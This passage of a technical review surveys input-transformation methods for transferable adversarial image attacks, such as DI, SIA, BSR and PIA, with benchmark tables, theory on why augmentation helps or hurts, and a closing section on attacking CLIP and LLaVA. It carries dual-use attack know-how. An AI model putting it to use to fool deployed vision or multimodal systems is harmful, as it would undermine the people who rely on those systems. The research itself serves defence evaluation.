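DI, SI, Admix and SSA apply one operation to the whole image. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) proposed SIA, which transforms each part of the image separately. The attacker cuts the image into a 3 by 3 grid with random boundaries and applies one of ten operations, chosen at random, to each block. The operations include shifts, flips, 180-degree rotation, resizing, brightness scaling, added noise and random deletion of pixels. The attack averages the gradients of 20 copies transformed this way.

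The blocks themselves stay where they are, and this is the "structure" in the name. A dog's head may appear upside down and its legs too dark, but the body is still between the head and the tail. (Liang and colleagues describe SIA as shuffling blocks, which doesn't match the original method.)

Wang and colleagues started from the idea that attacks transfer better when their views differ more from the original image, as long as the object remains recognisable. They measured the difference with LPIPS, a score that compares two images by their features in a neural network. Admix's views scored 0.73 and SI's 0.48, and Admix transferred better. SSA doesn't fit this pattern, because its views scored only 0.34, below SI and DI, yet it was the strongest earlier attack in most of their tests.

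With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, SIA averaged a 92.1% success rate across seven victim models, against 59.7% for MI. Leaving out any one of the ten operations lowered the average to between 88.3% and 90.7%, so no single operation explains the result. Transforming blocks separately did matter, since applying the same number of random operations in sequence to the whole image beat MI but not SIA. Transfer was highest with a 3 by 3 grid and slightly lower with finer grids.

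BSR (block shuffle and rotation) breaks the structure that SIA preserves. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) cuts the image into a 2 by 2 grid, shuffles the four blocks, rotates each by up to 24 degrees in either direction, and fills the gaps with zeros. Four blocks have 24 possible orders, so about one view in 24 keeps the original layout. BSR also averages over 20 views.

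They observed that attacked images produce different heatmaps on the surrogate and the victim, where a heatmap shows which regions of an image most influence a network's answer. Shuffling the blocks changes the surrogate's heatmap, so a perturbation that works across many shuffles should depend less on any one pattern of attention. The observed difference between heatmaps is in tension with the argument for SSA, which assumes that much the same regions influence different networks. Since both attacks work, the success of either one is not strong evidence for its explanation.

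Inception-v3 still classified about 86.8% of the shuffled and rotated images correctly. With that network as the surrogate, BSR raised the success rate from Admix's 82.2% to 96.2% on Inception-v4, and from 38.7% to 55.0% on an adversarially trained Inception-v3. Shuffling alone and rotation alone each improved on MI, and combining them worked better than either. Using more than three blocks per side, or rotations well beyond 24 degrees, disrupted the image too much and lowered transfer.

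### SID and PIA: scale, position and viewpoint

SID, described in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), applies the ideas behind DI in a stronger form. It is based on the observation that a classifier should give an object the same label wherever it appears in the frame. SID first blends local areas of the image, using both pixel values and frequencies. It then shrinks the result to several sizes and places it at random positions, so the surrogate receives multiple copies per step instead of DI's one.

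Liang and colleagues' PIA, the perspective attack, tilts the image. A photograph of a poster taken from one side shows a rectangle with its far edge shortened, and PIA applies this kind of distortion digitally. A pixel at $(u, v)$ moves to

$$u' = \frac{a_1 u + a_2 v + a_3}{w}, \qquad v' = \frac{b_1 u + b_2 v + b_3}{w}, \qquad w = c_1 u + c_2 v + 1$$

The eight numbers $a_1$ to $c_2$ determine the whole distortion, so it has eight degrees of freedom. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are zero, $w$ equals 1 everywhere and parallel lines stay parallel. Otherwise, parallel lines can converge, as railway tracks do in a photograph.

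PIA moves the four corners of the image at random and solves for these numbers from the corners' old and new positions. Each corner has two coordinates, so the four corners give eight equations. In the standard setting, a corner can move by up to 30% of the image's side in each direction, or about 90 pixels on an image 299 pixels wide. Parts of the image that land outside the frame are lost.

Moving all four corners independently almost never produces a simpler change such as a plain shift. Liang and colleagues calculate that the corners form an exact parallelogram about once in 70,000 draws. They therefore mix four sampling methods, each with its own probability. The table's last column gives the average attack success rate, in percent, when each method is used alone with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

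| Corners drawn at random | Where the other corners go | Degrees of freedom | Probability | Success if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | – | 8 | 0.4 | 80.7 |
| Three | The fourth completes a parallelogram | 6 | 0.3 | 76.9 |
| Two opposite corners | The others complete a rectangle | 4 | 0.2 | 75.2 |
| One | All corners move by the same amount | 2 | 0.1 | 73.6 |

The mixture reaches a success rate of 82.9%. Success rises with each added degree of freedom. In the version with eight degrees of freedom, setting $c_1$ and $c_2$ to zero lowers the success rate from 80.7% to 77.0%, so perspective contributes to the result.

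Most of PIA's gain over MI, however, comes from plain shifts rather than perspective changes. MI averages 49.5% on the same models, and the two-degree version of PIA, which only shifts images, raises this to 73.6%, or 24 of the 33 points that PIA adds. This version runs the surrogate on 20 images shifted by up to 90 pixels, whereas TI only imitates small shifts and reaches 55.3%. The gap between them is further reason to treat TI as a smoothing filter.

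Small distortions are also effective. When Liang and colleagues limited each corner's movement to 5% of the side length, PIA still averaged 76.2% success. Success peaked at a 30% limit and fell to 78.1% at 45%, where many views are badly distorted.

They also argue that warping which bends straight lines makes the gradients less reliable. After tuning, elastic deformation stayed below 70% on average, and thin-plate splines, a smoother kind of warping, stayed below 75%. But DeCoWA, another attack in their comparison, uses a constrained form of elastic deformation and reaches 77.2%, about the same as BSR, so the problem may be uncontrolled warping more than bent lines.

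### Which single method transfers best?

The next table compares the methods with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. All figures are untargeted success rates in percent. Liang and colleagues tested eight models, including the surrogate, on which every attack succeeds 100% of the time. Including it raises every average and narrows the gaps between methods, so the table also gives the average over the other seven. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers thirteen models: the surrogate, seven undefended victims and five defences. The views are taken from each method's original settings.

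| Attack | Views per step | Liang and colleagues, all 8 models | Same, 7 victims | Wang and colleagues, all 13 models | Same, 7 undefended victims | Same, 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 1 | 49.5 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| TI | 1 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| SI | 5 | – | – | 47.9 | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| DI | 1 | 60.0 | 54.3 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Admix | 15 | – | – | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.7 |
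| SSA | 20 | – | – | 68.7 | 75.6 | 53.1 |
| SIA | 20 | 76.0 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 81.0 | 51.7 |
| BSR | 20 | 77.1 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| SID | 20 | 82.2 | 79.7 | – | – | – |
| PIA | 20 | 82.9 | 80.5 | – | – | – |

The methods that appear in both comparisons rank in the same order. This agreement is useful because Xiaosen Wang, who leads the benchmark, also co-wrote the Admix, SIA and BSR papers, while Liang and colleagues are a separate group. The absolute numbers aren't comparable because the two groups used different victim models, image sizes and step sizes.

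Results differ most clearly for TI. Liang and colleagues find that it adds about six points to MI. In the benchmark, a loss of three points on undefended victims offsets a gain of six on defences. That gain comes mostly from DiffPure, which cleans the input with an image generator; attack success against it rises from 13.3% to 32.3%.

PIA's lead over SID is small. Liang and colleagues ran both attacks five times, and PIA averaged about one point higher. In the main results, the gap shrinks to 0.1 points with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate. BSR does better than SIA with ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2 as surrogates, but worse with DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. It seems reasonable to treat SID and PIA as roughly tied for first place, with SIA and BSR roughly tied behind them. The benchmark does not include SID or PIA, so the evidence for how they compare with the others comes mainly from the paper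 that introduced PIA.

The averages also don't show where the newer methods help. In Liang and colleagues' results, DI already fools DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2 at least 95% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. On the four transformer victim models, the average rises from 19.0% for MI to 27.9% for DI, 53.1% for SIA and 66.4% for PIA.

DI trails the best methods partly because it uses fewer views. The benchmark includes an ensemble version of DI, from Zou and colleagues, which averages over several copies resized by different and larger amounts. It scores 68.1% across the thirteen models, compared with 49.6% for ordinary DI. This is well above Admix, which uses 15 views, and almost level with SSA, which uses 20. Liang and colleagues also list a variant called MI-PIA that averages only 63.2%, possibly because it uses fewer views. They don't explain how it differs from the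 PIA that averages 82.9%, which also uses momentum. The number of views isn't the only factor, since Admix uses more views than the ensemble version of DI and still does worse.

Some attacks in the benchmark score higher than any in the table. The highest is OPS at 91.2%, but it combines many transformations and perturbations and needs far more gradient computations. The ranking may depend on the kind of surrogate. In the SIA experiments, DI transferred better than Admix when the surrogate was a transformer, while Admix transferred better when it was a convolutional network.

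The differences between methods depend heavily on the defence. In the benchmark, replacing MI with BSR raises success against HGD, the perturbation-removing network, from 17.9% to 84.7%, but against the adversarially trained model it raises success only from 40.6% to 44.8%. In Liang and colleagues' tests against an adversarially trained model, SID and PIA succeed 42.2% and 42.4% of the time, little better than BSR at 40.9%.

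## Why does augmentation improve transfer between classifiers, and when does it hurt?

Researchers usually explain augmentation's gains by saying that it keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate, makes the gradient smoother, or turns one surrogate into something like an ensemble. These explanations overlap because they all describe the same averaged gradient, and none of them covers how the surrogate was trained, which matters a great deal. DI helps when the surrogate is an ordinary classifier but usually hurts when it is adversarially trained.

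### Overfitting to the surrogate

In the overfitting analogy, the surrogate is the perturbation's training data, and augmentation helps as it does in ordinary training, where flipping and cropping photographs makes them harder for a network to memorise. This fits the early DI results with six surrogates at once, where success fell on the surrogates and rose on the unseen network.

If the analogy were close, methods that reduce overfitting in training would also make attacks transfer better. Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) collected 46 such methods in *The Ultimate Combo* and added ten of them, one at a time, to an attack that already used DI, SI and TI. The surrogate was Inception-v3 and the budget was 16/255. The table gives untargeted success rates for some of these additions, in percent, averaged over eleven other ImageNet classifiers.

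| Added augmentation | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8 |
| Greyscale | 87.0 |
| Random colour changes | 85.9 |
| Erasing a random rectangle | 84.9 |
| AutoAugment | 82.9 |
| Sharpening | 80.1 |
| Repainting in the style of a Picasso | 73.5 |
| CutMix | 54.0 |

Greyscale, one of the simplest augmentations, helped most. AutoAugment, a policy learned automatically for training classifiers, raised attack success by about one point. CutMix, which also comes from classifier training, lowered it by almost 28 points. The analogy with classifier training gives a reason to try augmentation, but it doesn't predict which augmentations will work.

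Some of the failures probably occur because the surrogate no longer recognises the views. CutMix, for example, pasted in patches of up to half the image. In another test, Yun and colleagues applied several augmentations to each image in sequence. The surrogate then classified only 21.0% of the views correctly, and the attack's average success rate was 26.1%. When they used each augmentation to produce separate views, the surrogate classified 82.4% correctly and the average success rate was 88.9%.

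The analogy also applies only to the perturbation. Augmenting the surrogate's training photographs reduces transfer, as *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. At a budget of 8/255, attacks from an ordinary surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 79.9% of the time. The rate fell to 57.1% when the surrogate was trained with mixup and to 46.4% with CutMix, and stronger versions of both lowered it further.

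### Smoother gradients

A classifier's gradient can change direction sharply between one attack step and the next. Yun and colleagues argue that many of these changes reflect peculiarities of the surrogate, so a gradient that changes gradually should transfer better. They prove that averaging over random noise limits how fast it can change. Let $L$ be the greatest length the gradient can have, and replace the gradient at $x$ with its average over Gaussian noise ξ of standard deviation σ:

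$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x J(F(x+\xi), y)\big]$$

For any two images $x$ and $x'$, the averaged gradients then satisfy

$$\|\hat f(x) - \hat f(x')\| \le \frac{L}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\|x - x'\|$$

Doubling the noise halves the bound. (The paper prints σ² in the denominator, but the integral in its proof gives σ.)

A loss with a V-shaped crease shows why this works. The gradient is −L on one side of the crease and +L on the other, so without averaging it jumps by 2L at the crease. With averaging, some of a point's noisy copies fall on each side when the point is near the crease, and the share on each side changes gradually as the point moves. The averaged gradient therefore rises smoothly from −L to +L. Its steepest slope, at the crease, is about 0.8L/σ, which equals the bound, so the bound can't be improved in general.

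The theorem is limited as an explanation of transfer. It covers an average over infinitely many noisy copies, but attacks use a finite number. The proof extends to other kinds of added noise whose density has no sharp edges, but resizing an image doesn't add noise to it, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge they can't confirm that all their augmentations meet the condition. The theorem also doesn't involve the victim model, and even a perfectly smooth gradient can point in a direction that has no effect on any other network.

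Their experiment only partly supports the idea. Attacks whose gradients were more similar at consecutive steps tended to transfer better. However, the attack with the most similar gradients, which added Gaussian noise, transferred slightly worse than one with less similar gradients. The number of views may also explain part of the trend, because averaging more views makes consecutive gradients more alike whatever the transformation. The paper's two new combinations used 30 and 165 views, while three of the four older attacks used 15 or fewer.

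Zhang and colleagues add the missing victim. They build on an earlier theorem and derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which has the form

$$P(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$$

Here $C$ and $k$ are positive, and $C$ grows as the surrogate's loss becomes smoother. $S$ is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and victim's gradients at the image where they agree least. Because $S$ depends on the worst image, the bound is more useful for showing how smoothness and gradient similarity affect transfer than for calculating numerical values. It implies that a smoother surrogate can still transfer worse if its gradient is also less aligned with the victim's.

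Adversarial training seems to improve a surrogate in small amounts but can make it worse in large amounts. Training on perturbed images penalises sharp curvature in the loss, so the loss becomes smoother, quickly at first and then hardly at all. Meanwhile, Zhang and colleagues find that the gradient gradually becomes less like that of ordinary networks, and they suggest this happens because perturbed training images differ from natural photographs.

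### One surrogate as an ensemble

SI's inventors argued that darkened copies of an image can serve as substitutes for extra surrogates. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to every augmentation. It treats N views as an ensemble of N models, $F \circ T_1$ to $F \circ T_N$, each a transformation followed by the surrogate.

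These models share the same weights, so they can differ only in the input the surrogate receives. Liu and colleagues split the surrogate into its early layers $h$, the "frontend", and the remaining layers $g$, so each member of the ensemble is $g \circ h \circ T_i$. If two views look different to a person but produce nearly the same response in $h$, their gradients will be nearly the same, and the second view adds little. Views also don't help if they differ only in ways that this surrogate's early layers respond to and the victim's do not.

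To check whether two networks respond to the same differences, Liu and colleagues record how far each view moves the early response from its value for the untransformed image:

$$\Delta_i = h(T_i(x)) - h(x)$$

They compute the distance between $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ for every pair of views, once with the early layers of ResNet-18 and once with those of a vision transformer. They then compare the two tables of distances, because the networks' features can't be compared directly. If the tables match, views that differ for one network also differ for the other. Liu and colleagues note that a match isn't enough for transfer, because the views must also differ substantially.

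They designed an attack on this principle, called FRO, which stretches and shrinks parts of the image and then tilts the whole. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it averages 88.7% over ten other classifiers, against 84.8% for the best of five rival attacks. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, it averages 85.9%, slightly below SID's 86.7%. FRO's good results are only indirect evidence for the principle, since FRO also resembles earlier methods that had other justifications.

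Because an attack with more views has a larger ensemble, Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks using the same number of views for each. They tested ensemble sizes from 10 to 101 and found that more views generally helped, though some methods gained much more than others.

OPS led SIA by about 20 points in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where it used far more gradient computations. In the comparison at 21 views each, OPS averages 80.6% against SIA's 78.5% with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, but 69.0% against 78.0% with Inception-v3. Although the two studies used different surrogates and victims, most of OPS's lead in the benchmark probably came from the extra computation.

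### The Scissors Effect

All three accounts suggest that DI should help with any surrogate that still recognises the resized image. Jiang and Chen tested this by running the same attacks on two ResNet-50 surrogates, one trained normally and the other adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. They ran MI with and without DI on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ten steps and a budget of 16/255. They used the version of DI that shrinks the image and applied it at every step. All four victims were ordinary classifiers. The figures are untargeted success rates in percent.

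| Surrogate | Attack | Average | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MI | 44.0 | 51.9 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary | MI with DI | 58.6 | 66.5 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 64.6 |
| Adversarially trained | MI | 76.0 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| Adversarially trained | MI with DI | 65.7 | 80.9 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 |

DI raises the success rate by an average of 14.6 points with the ordinary surrogate and lowers it by 10.3 points with the adversarially trained one. Both effects grow steadily as the probability p of applying DI rises from 0 to 1. Even after this loss, the adversarially trained surrogate remains the stronger of the two.

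The effect doesn't depend on how similar the surrogate and victim are. When both were ResNet-50s, DI still slightly helped an ordinary surrogate against adversarially trained victims, but it lowered an adversarially trained surrogate's success against an ordinary victim by 11.6 points. The direction of the effect was the same across four methods of adversarial training and several architectures, and in a small targeted test. TI hurt transfer even more than DI. With a narrow 5-by-5-pixel kernel, it lowered success on Swin from 67.6% to 49.2%.

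Jiang and Chen also added DI to ten attacks, including Admix, SSA, SIA and BSR, with Swin as the victim. DI lowered success for all ten with the adversarially trained surrogate and raised it for nine with the ordinary one. Most of the changes were small, and the attacks are so similar that the ten amount to four or five independent tests. With the ordinary surrogate, SIA and BSR beat MI by less than two points, while other groups report average gains of more than 25. The attacks may have run in unusually weak settings, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the table above.

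### How much adversarial training does it take?

Jiang and Chen varied only the strength of training by using ResNet-50s that another group had trained in the same way with increasingly large perturbations. The first column gives the largest perturbation in training, and the "DI" columns give the change in percentage points when the attack adds DI.

| Training perturbation | Swin, MI | Swin, DI | ViT, MI | ViT, DI |
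|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | +13.0 | 34.4 | +16.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | −5.5 | 91.8 | −0.7 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | −6.9 | 90.0 | +0.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | −12.5 | 87.8 | −5.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | −10.9 | 78.8 | −7.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | −6.6 | 62.6 | −9.7 |

The MI columns show the rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues describe. Adversarial training with perturbations of half a pixel level more than doubles transfer, and stronger training gradually reverses the gain. DI's effect changes sign somewhere between no adversarial training and training at 2/255. On Swin, the sign changes at very small training perturbations, while on ViT, DI has no measurable effect at the two smallest.

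The choice of surrogate also matters much more here than augmentation does. DI raises the ordinary surrogate's success rate on Swin to 54.2%, while a slightly adversarially trained surrogate reaches 88.4% without augmentation.

### Is it the resizing or the shifting?

When DI shrinks an image, it can shift the image only within the space this frees, so resizing and shifting can't vary separately. Jiang and Chen therefore used a version that enlarges the image by up to 10%, and tested every combination of resizing and shifting. The figures are average success rates in percent.

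| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

With adversarially trained surrogates, both resizing and shifting reduce transfer, and resizing does about four times as much harm. Resizing lowers transfer by an average of 9.7 points (9.5 without shifting, 9.9 with it), while shifting lowers it by an average of 2.3 (2.1 without resizing, 2.5 with it). With ordinary surrogates, both improve transfer, and shifting helps more.

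With the same surrogates and victims, adversarially trained surrogates lost 14.2 points under the version of DI that enlarges images and 9.1 points under the version that shrinks them.

Resizing blurs an image slightly because each new pixel is a blend of old ones. Jiang and Chen suspected that this blur causes the harm, so they repeated the main experiment with bicubic interpolation, which keeps the image sharper. The loss with the adversarially trained surrogate fell from 10.4 points to 5.1, while the gain with the ordinary surrogate hardly changed. This supports their suspicion, and it fits the large loss from TI, which blurs the gradient directly.

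### Noise and displacement

Jiang and Chen propose that DI hurts by biasing the gradient and helps by reducing its variance. Averaging over resized images moves the gradient away from its original direction, but it also cancels noise. An ordinary network's gradient changes a lot when the image changes by less than one pixel level, so there is a lot of noise to remove. An adversarially trained network's gradient is already stable, so DI biases it without much benefit.

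They measured both quantities by averaging 20 DI gradients for each image. The variance ratio is the randomness left in that average divided by the noise in a single ordinary gradient, so values below 1 mean that DI reduces noise. Displacement is the distance between the averaged gradient and the original one, divided by the original's length. The table lists five of their fifteen surrogates and DI's effect on attack success against Swin, in percentage points.

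| Surrogate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance ratio | Displacement | Effect of DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.93 | +13.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained at 2/255 | 51.6 | 1.79 | 0.96 | −12.5 |
| ResNet-50, trained at 4/255 | 39.6 | 1.43 | 0.96 | −10.9 |
| ViT-B, trained at 8/255 | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 | −6.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained at 8/255 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.95 | −6.6 |

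DI reduced variance for all six ordinary surrogates and increased it for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones. Displacement was similarly large in both groups, averaging 0.98 for the ordinary surrogates and 0.85 for the adversarially trained ones. The groups differ in how much noise DI removes, as the proposal requires.

The measurements don't explain the size of the harm, though. The ViT has by far the highest variance ratio in the table but loses the least. The attack also takes one DI gradient per step instead of 20, which makes the variance ratio 20 times as high, or about 1.1 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Any reduction in noise therefore has to build up over several steps through momentum.

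DI also does not visibly turn the surrogate's gradient toward or away from the victim's. On untransformed images, it raised the cosine similarity between the signs of the two gradients by 0.005 for the ordinary surrogate and lowered it by less than 0.001 for adversarially trained ones. These changes are far too small to explain swings of ten points or more. However, similarity over the whole course of the attack did predict, to some extent, the images on which DI would hurt transfer.

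### A model with a crossover

A simple model shows how the same operation can help one surrogate and hurt another. Jiang and Chen treat the surrogate's gradient as a fixed signal μ plus random noise, and assume that the signal is the direction that fools the victim. Let ρ be the squared length of the signal divided by the average squared length of the noise. The quality of an attack direction is the part of it that lies along the signal, relative to its overall size. Without DI, the square of that quality is

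$$A_0^2 = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The same fraction measures gradient consistency, meaning how well two noisy gradients of the same image agree on average. It is near 0 when noise dominates and near 1 when the gradient is stable.

DI applies a resizing operation $R$ to each noisy gradient and averages the results. Three numbers describe its effect:

- $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the resized signal and the original one.
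- $g$ is the share of the signal's squared length that survives resizing.
- κ is the share of the noise's squared length that survives resizing and averaging.

The part of the signal that still points the right way has squared length $c^2 g\|\mu\|^2$, and the whole averaged gradient has an expected squared length of $g\|\mu\|^2 + \kappa\|\mu\|^2/\rho$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$A_{\mathrm{DI}}^2 = \frac{c^2\rho}{\rho + \kappa/g}$$

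DI helps when $A_{\mathrm{DI}}^2$ is larger than $A_0^2$, which means $c^2(1+\rho) > \rho + \kappa/g$. Solving for ρ, and then converting to consistency, gives the threshold below which DI helps:

$$\rho^* = \frac{c^2 - \kappa/g}{1-c^2}, \qquad \tau^* = \frac{\rho^*}{1+\rho^*} = \frac{c^2-\kappa/g}{1-\kappa/g}$$

A threshold above zero exists only if κ/g is smaller than $c^2$, so averaging has to remove enough noise to make up for the change in direction.

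If c = 0.95 and κ/g = 0.05, then c² = 0.9025, ρ* = 0.8525/0.0975 ≈ 8.7, and τ* = 0.8525/0.95 ≈ 0.90, so DI helps when the surrogate's consistency is below about 0.90 and hurts when it is above. This κ/g is roughly what averaging 20 gradients would give if resizing shrank signal and noise equally. DI raises the quality of the direction from 0.71 to 0.93 for a noisy surrogate with ρ = 1 (consistency 0.5), but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 for a stable one with ρ = 37 (consistency 0.97).

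Measured values of c for real surrogates run from 0.18 to 0.82, well below 0.95. The ordinary ResNet-50 has c = 0.386 and κ/g = 0.122, which gives a threshold of about 0.03. Its measured consistency is 0.50, so the model predicts that DI will hurt it, but DI adds about 15 points. A version of the formula that allows for random resizing predicted harm for all seven surrogates in a fresh test and was right about two. The model also treats DI as a fixed linear operation on the gradient, and the error of that approximation was larger than the gradient. The model shows that a reversal is possible, but it doesn't explain the one that Jiang and Chen observed.

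### A test before the attack

Their practical rule is the same for every model. An attacker computes the surrogate's gradient for an image and for five copies with random changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, then averages the cosine similarity between the original image's gradient and each of the other five. If the average over a batch of images exceeds 0.92, the attacker turns DI off. Otherwise, the attacker applies it with probability 0.8. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers score between 0.36 and 0.90 on this test, and most adversarially trained ones score 0.98 or more. CLIP scores 0.72, which is within the ordinary range.

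Jiang and Chen fixed the threshold and recorded their predictions before testing seven new ImageNet surrogates. The rule correctly predicted whether DI would help or hurt transfer for all seven. DI improved transfer from the five ordinary surrogates by 9.8 to 23.3 points and reduced it from the two adversarially trained ones by 2.2 and 0.8 points, though the smaller reduction could be due to chance.

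The rule works less well when applied to each image separately. Two ordinary surrogates, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, have averages close to the threshold, so the rule turned DI off for 62% and 43% of their images. Results were 7.4 and 6.4 points worse than with DI left on. The probe also has no demonstrated advantage over knowing how the surrogate was trained. Each approach was right for 21 of 27 combinations of surrogate and dataset. The probe could be useful for a downloaded model with no reliable record of its training, but Jiang and Chen didn't test that case.

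### Where the account fails

The effect almost disappeared on the third dataset, CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of images only 32 pixels wide. DI changed success by between −0.1 and +1.5 points across seven surrogates, and the rule was right about three of them. An adversarially trained surrogate even had the largest gain. The small images may leave resizing less detail to destroy. Another explanation may be that all the victims were also adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, DI lowered one adversarially trained surrogate's success by 6.8 points against an ordinary victim but didn't lower it against an adversarially trained one. Jiang and Chen's results can't separate these two explanations.

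The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 is a more direct problem. It scores 0.80 on the probe, so the rule would turn DI on, yet DI lowers its success. Its variance ratio and displacement are almost the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's, so the noise-based account also predicts a gain. Jiang and Chen suspect that a ResNet-50 is too small for such strong training, since its accuracy on clean images falls from 76.1% to 54.5%. That might explain the unusual gradient, but not why DI hurts.

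Among the ten attacks, adding DI hurt SSA the most, lowering its success on Swin from 41.8% to 26.2% with the adversarially trained surrogate. Jiang and Chen tested and rejected one explanation for this, and they have no replacement. They had predicted that SSA makes the gradient more consistent by filtering out fine detail, which would push the surrogate further into the range where DI hurts. They wrote this prediction down before measuring consistency under SSA and several other methods, and consistency fell in all 24 measurements. With the adversarially trained surrogate, it fell from 0.97 to between 0.42 and 0.13 under SSA, depending on SSA's strength, and to about 0.27 under SIA and BSR.

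In a separate run with 20 SSA views per step, DI lowered transfer from the adversarially trained surrogate by only 6.6 points and raised transfer from the ordinary one by 7.8, so how much DI hurts an adversarially trained surrogate depends on the settings. That run also suggests that SSA by itself helps the ordinary surrogate and hurts the adversarially trained one. SSA reached 73.8% with the ordinary surrogate and 54.1% with the adversarially trained one, whereas MI alone had reached about 41% and 68% on the same victim. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different runs.

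### What this means for testing a defence

A transfer test that leaves DI on by default can make a model look more robust than it is. In the main experiment, attacks on ConvNeXt from the adversarially trained surrogate failed on 49% of images with DI and 33% without it. An evaluator who tested only with DI would mistake the extra 16 points for robustness, although they come from a weaker attack.

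Most of the direct evidence for this comes from ordinary victims. The difference may be smaller against an adversarially trained defence, as it was on CIFAR-10, and Jiang and Chen's main ImageNet experiment included no such victims. Turning DI off everywhere would also be a mistake. At a budget of 4/255, DI lowered the adversarially trained surrogate's result from 34.9% to 32.0%, but the ordinary surrogate with DI reached 47.1%. A careful test therefore tries both kinds of surrogate, each with and without DI, and reports the strongest result.

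## Does the same explanation hold for vision-language encoders?

Most of the evidence on why augmentation works comes from classifiers. Retrieval models and many chatbots use encoders such as CLIP, which are trained to match images with captions. Researchers have only partly tested these explanations on them. CLIP's gradient resembles a classifier's, so DI should help. The gradients of transformer encoders also change greatly when the image shifts, which is a reason to average over many views. But augmentation changes only the images that one encoder receives, and attacks still transfer poorly between encoders from different families.

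### Is CLIP's gradient noisy enough for DI to help?

According to the noise-based account of the Scissors Effect, DI helps when the surrogate's gradient contains noise that averaging can remove. Jiang and Chen measured two signs of such noise in CLIP and eleven classifiers, using 200 ImageNet images. The first is gradient consistency, the similarity score they use to decide when to turn DI off. To compute the second, the high-frequency ratio, they split the gradient into coarse and fine patterns, took the logarithm of each pattern's strength, and calculated the share of the total from patterns above half the maximum frequency. The table shows the results for CLIP and five of the classifiers.

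| Model | Training | Consistency | High-frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial, 8/255 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

CLIP is within the ordinary range on both measures. The adversarially trained models have a high-frequency ratio of at most 0.35.

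The consistency figure may not apply to every attack on CLIP. Many attacks push the image's embedding away from that of the clean image:

$$J(\delta) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

At δ = 0 this loss is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and has no direction to compare. The 0.72 must therefore come from another loss, presumably one that uses CLIP as a classifier by comparing the image with category names.

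Jiang and Chen also ran one transfer test with CLIP as the surrogate and three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers as the victims. Applying DI at every step raised success from 13.9% to 14.5%, from 16.1% to 16.6% and from 8.4% to 9.0%. These gains are in the predicted direction but tiny, and the rates include images that the victims misclassify without any attack. DI also did little for other surrogates against victims of this kind, so this test was unlikely to reveal a large effect. The paper has no test against a retrieval model or a chatbot.

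### Do perturbations overfit to CLIP?

If a perturbation depends on the exact pixels the encoder received, a small change to the attacked image should weaken it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested this on LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder. They computed attacks with full access to the model, then added random noise to the attacked images before LLaVA processed them.

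Adding noise moved the attacked images' features back toward those of the clean images, raising the average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. LLaVA's captions and answers also recovered much of their quality, while its performance on clean images hardly changed. This supports the overfitting explanation for CLIP, but it shows only that noise weakens the perturbation on the model it was made for. A perturbation could withstand noise on that model and still fail on another encoder.

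Malik and colleagues also let the attacker average the loss over noisy copies of the image, which is a form of input augmentation. Adding noise to the finished adversarial image still restored much of LLaVA's performance. Averaging over a transformation during the attack therefore doesn't guarantee that the perturbation survives the same transformation later.

### What happens when the image shifts?

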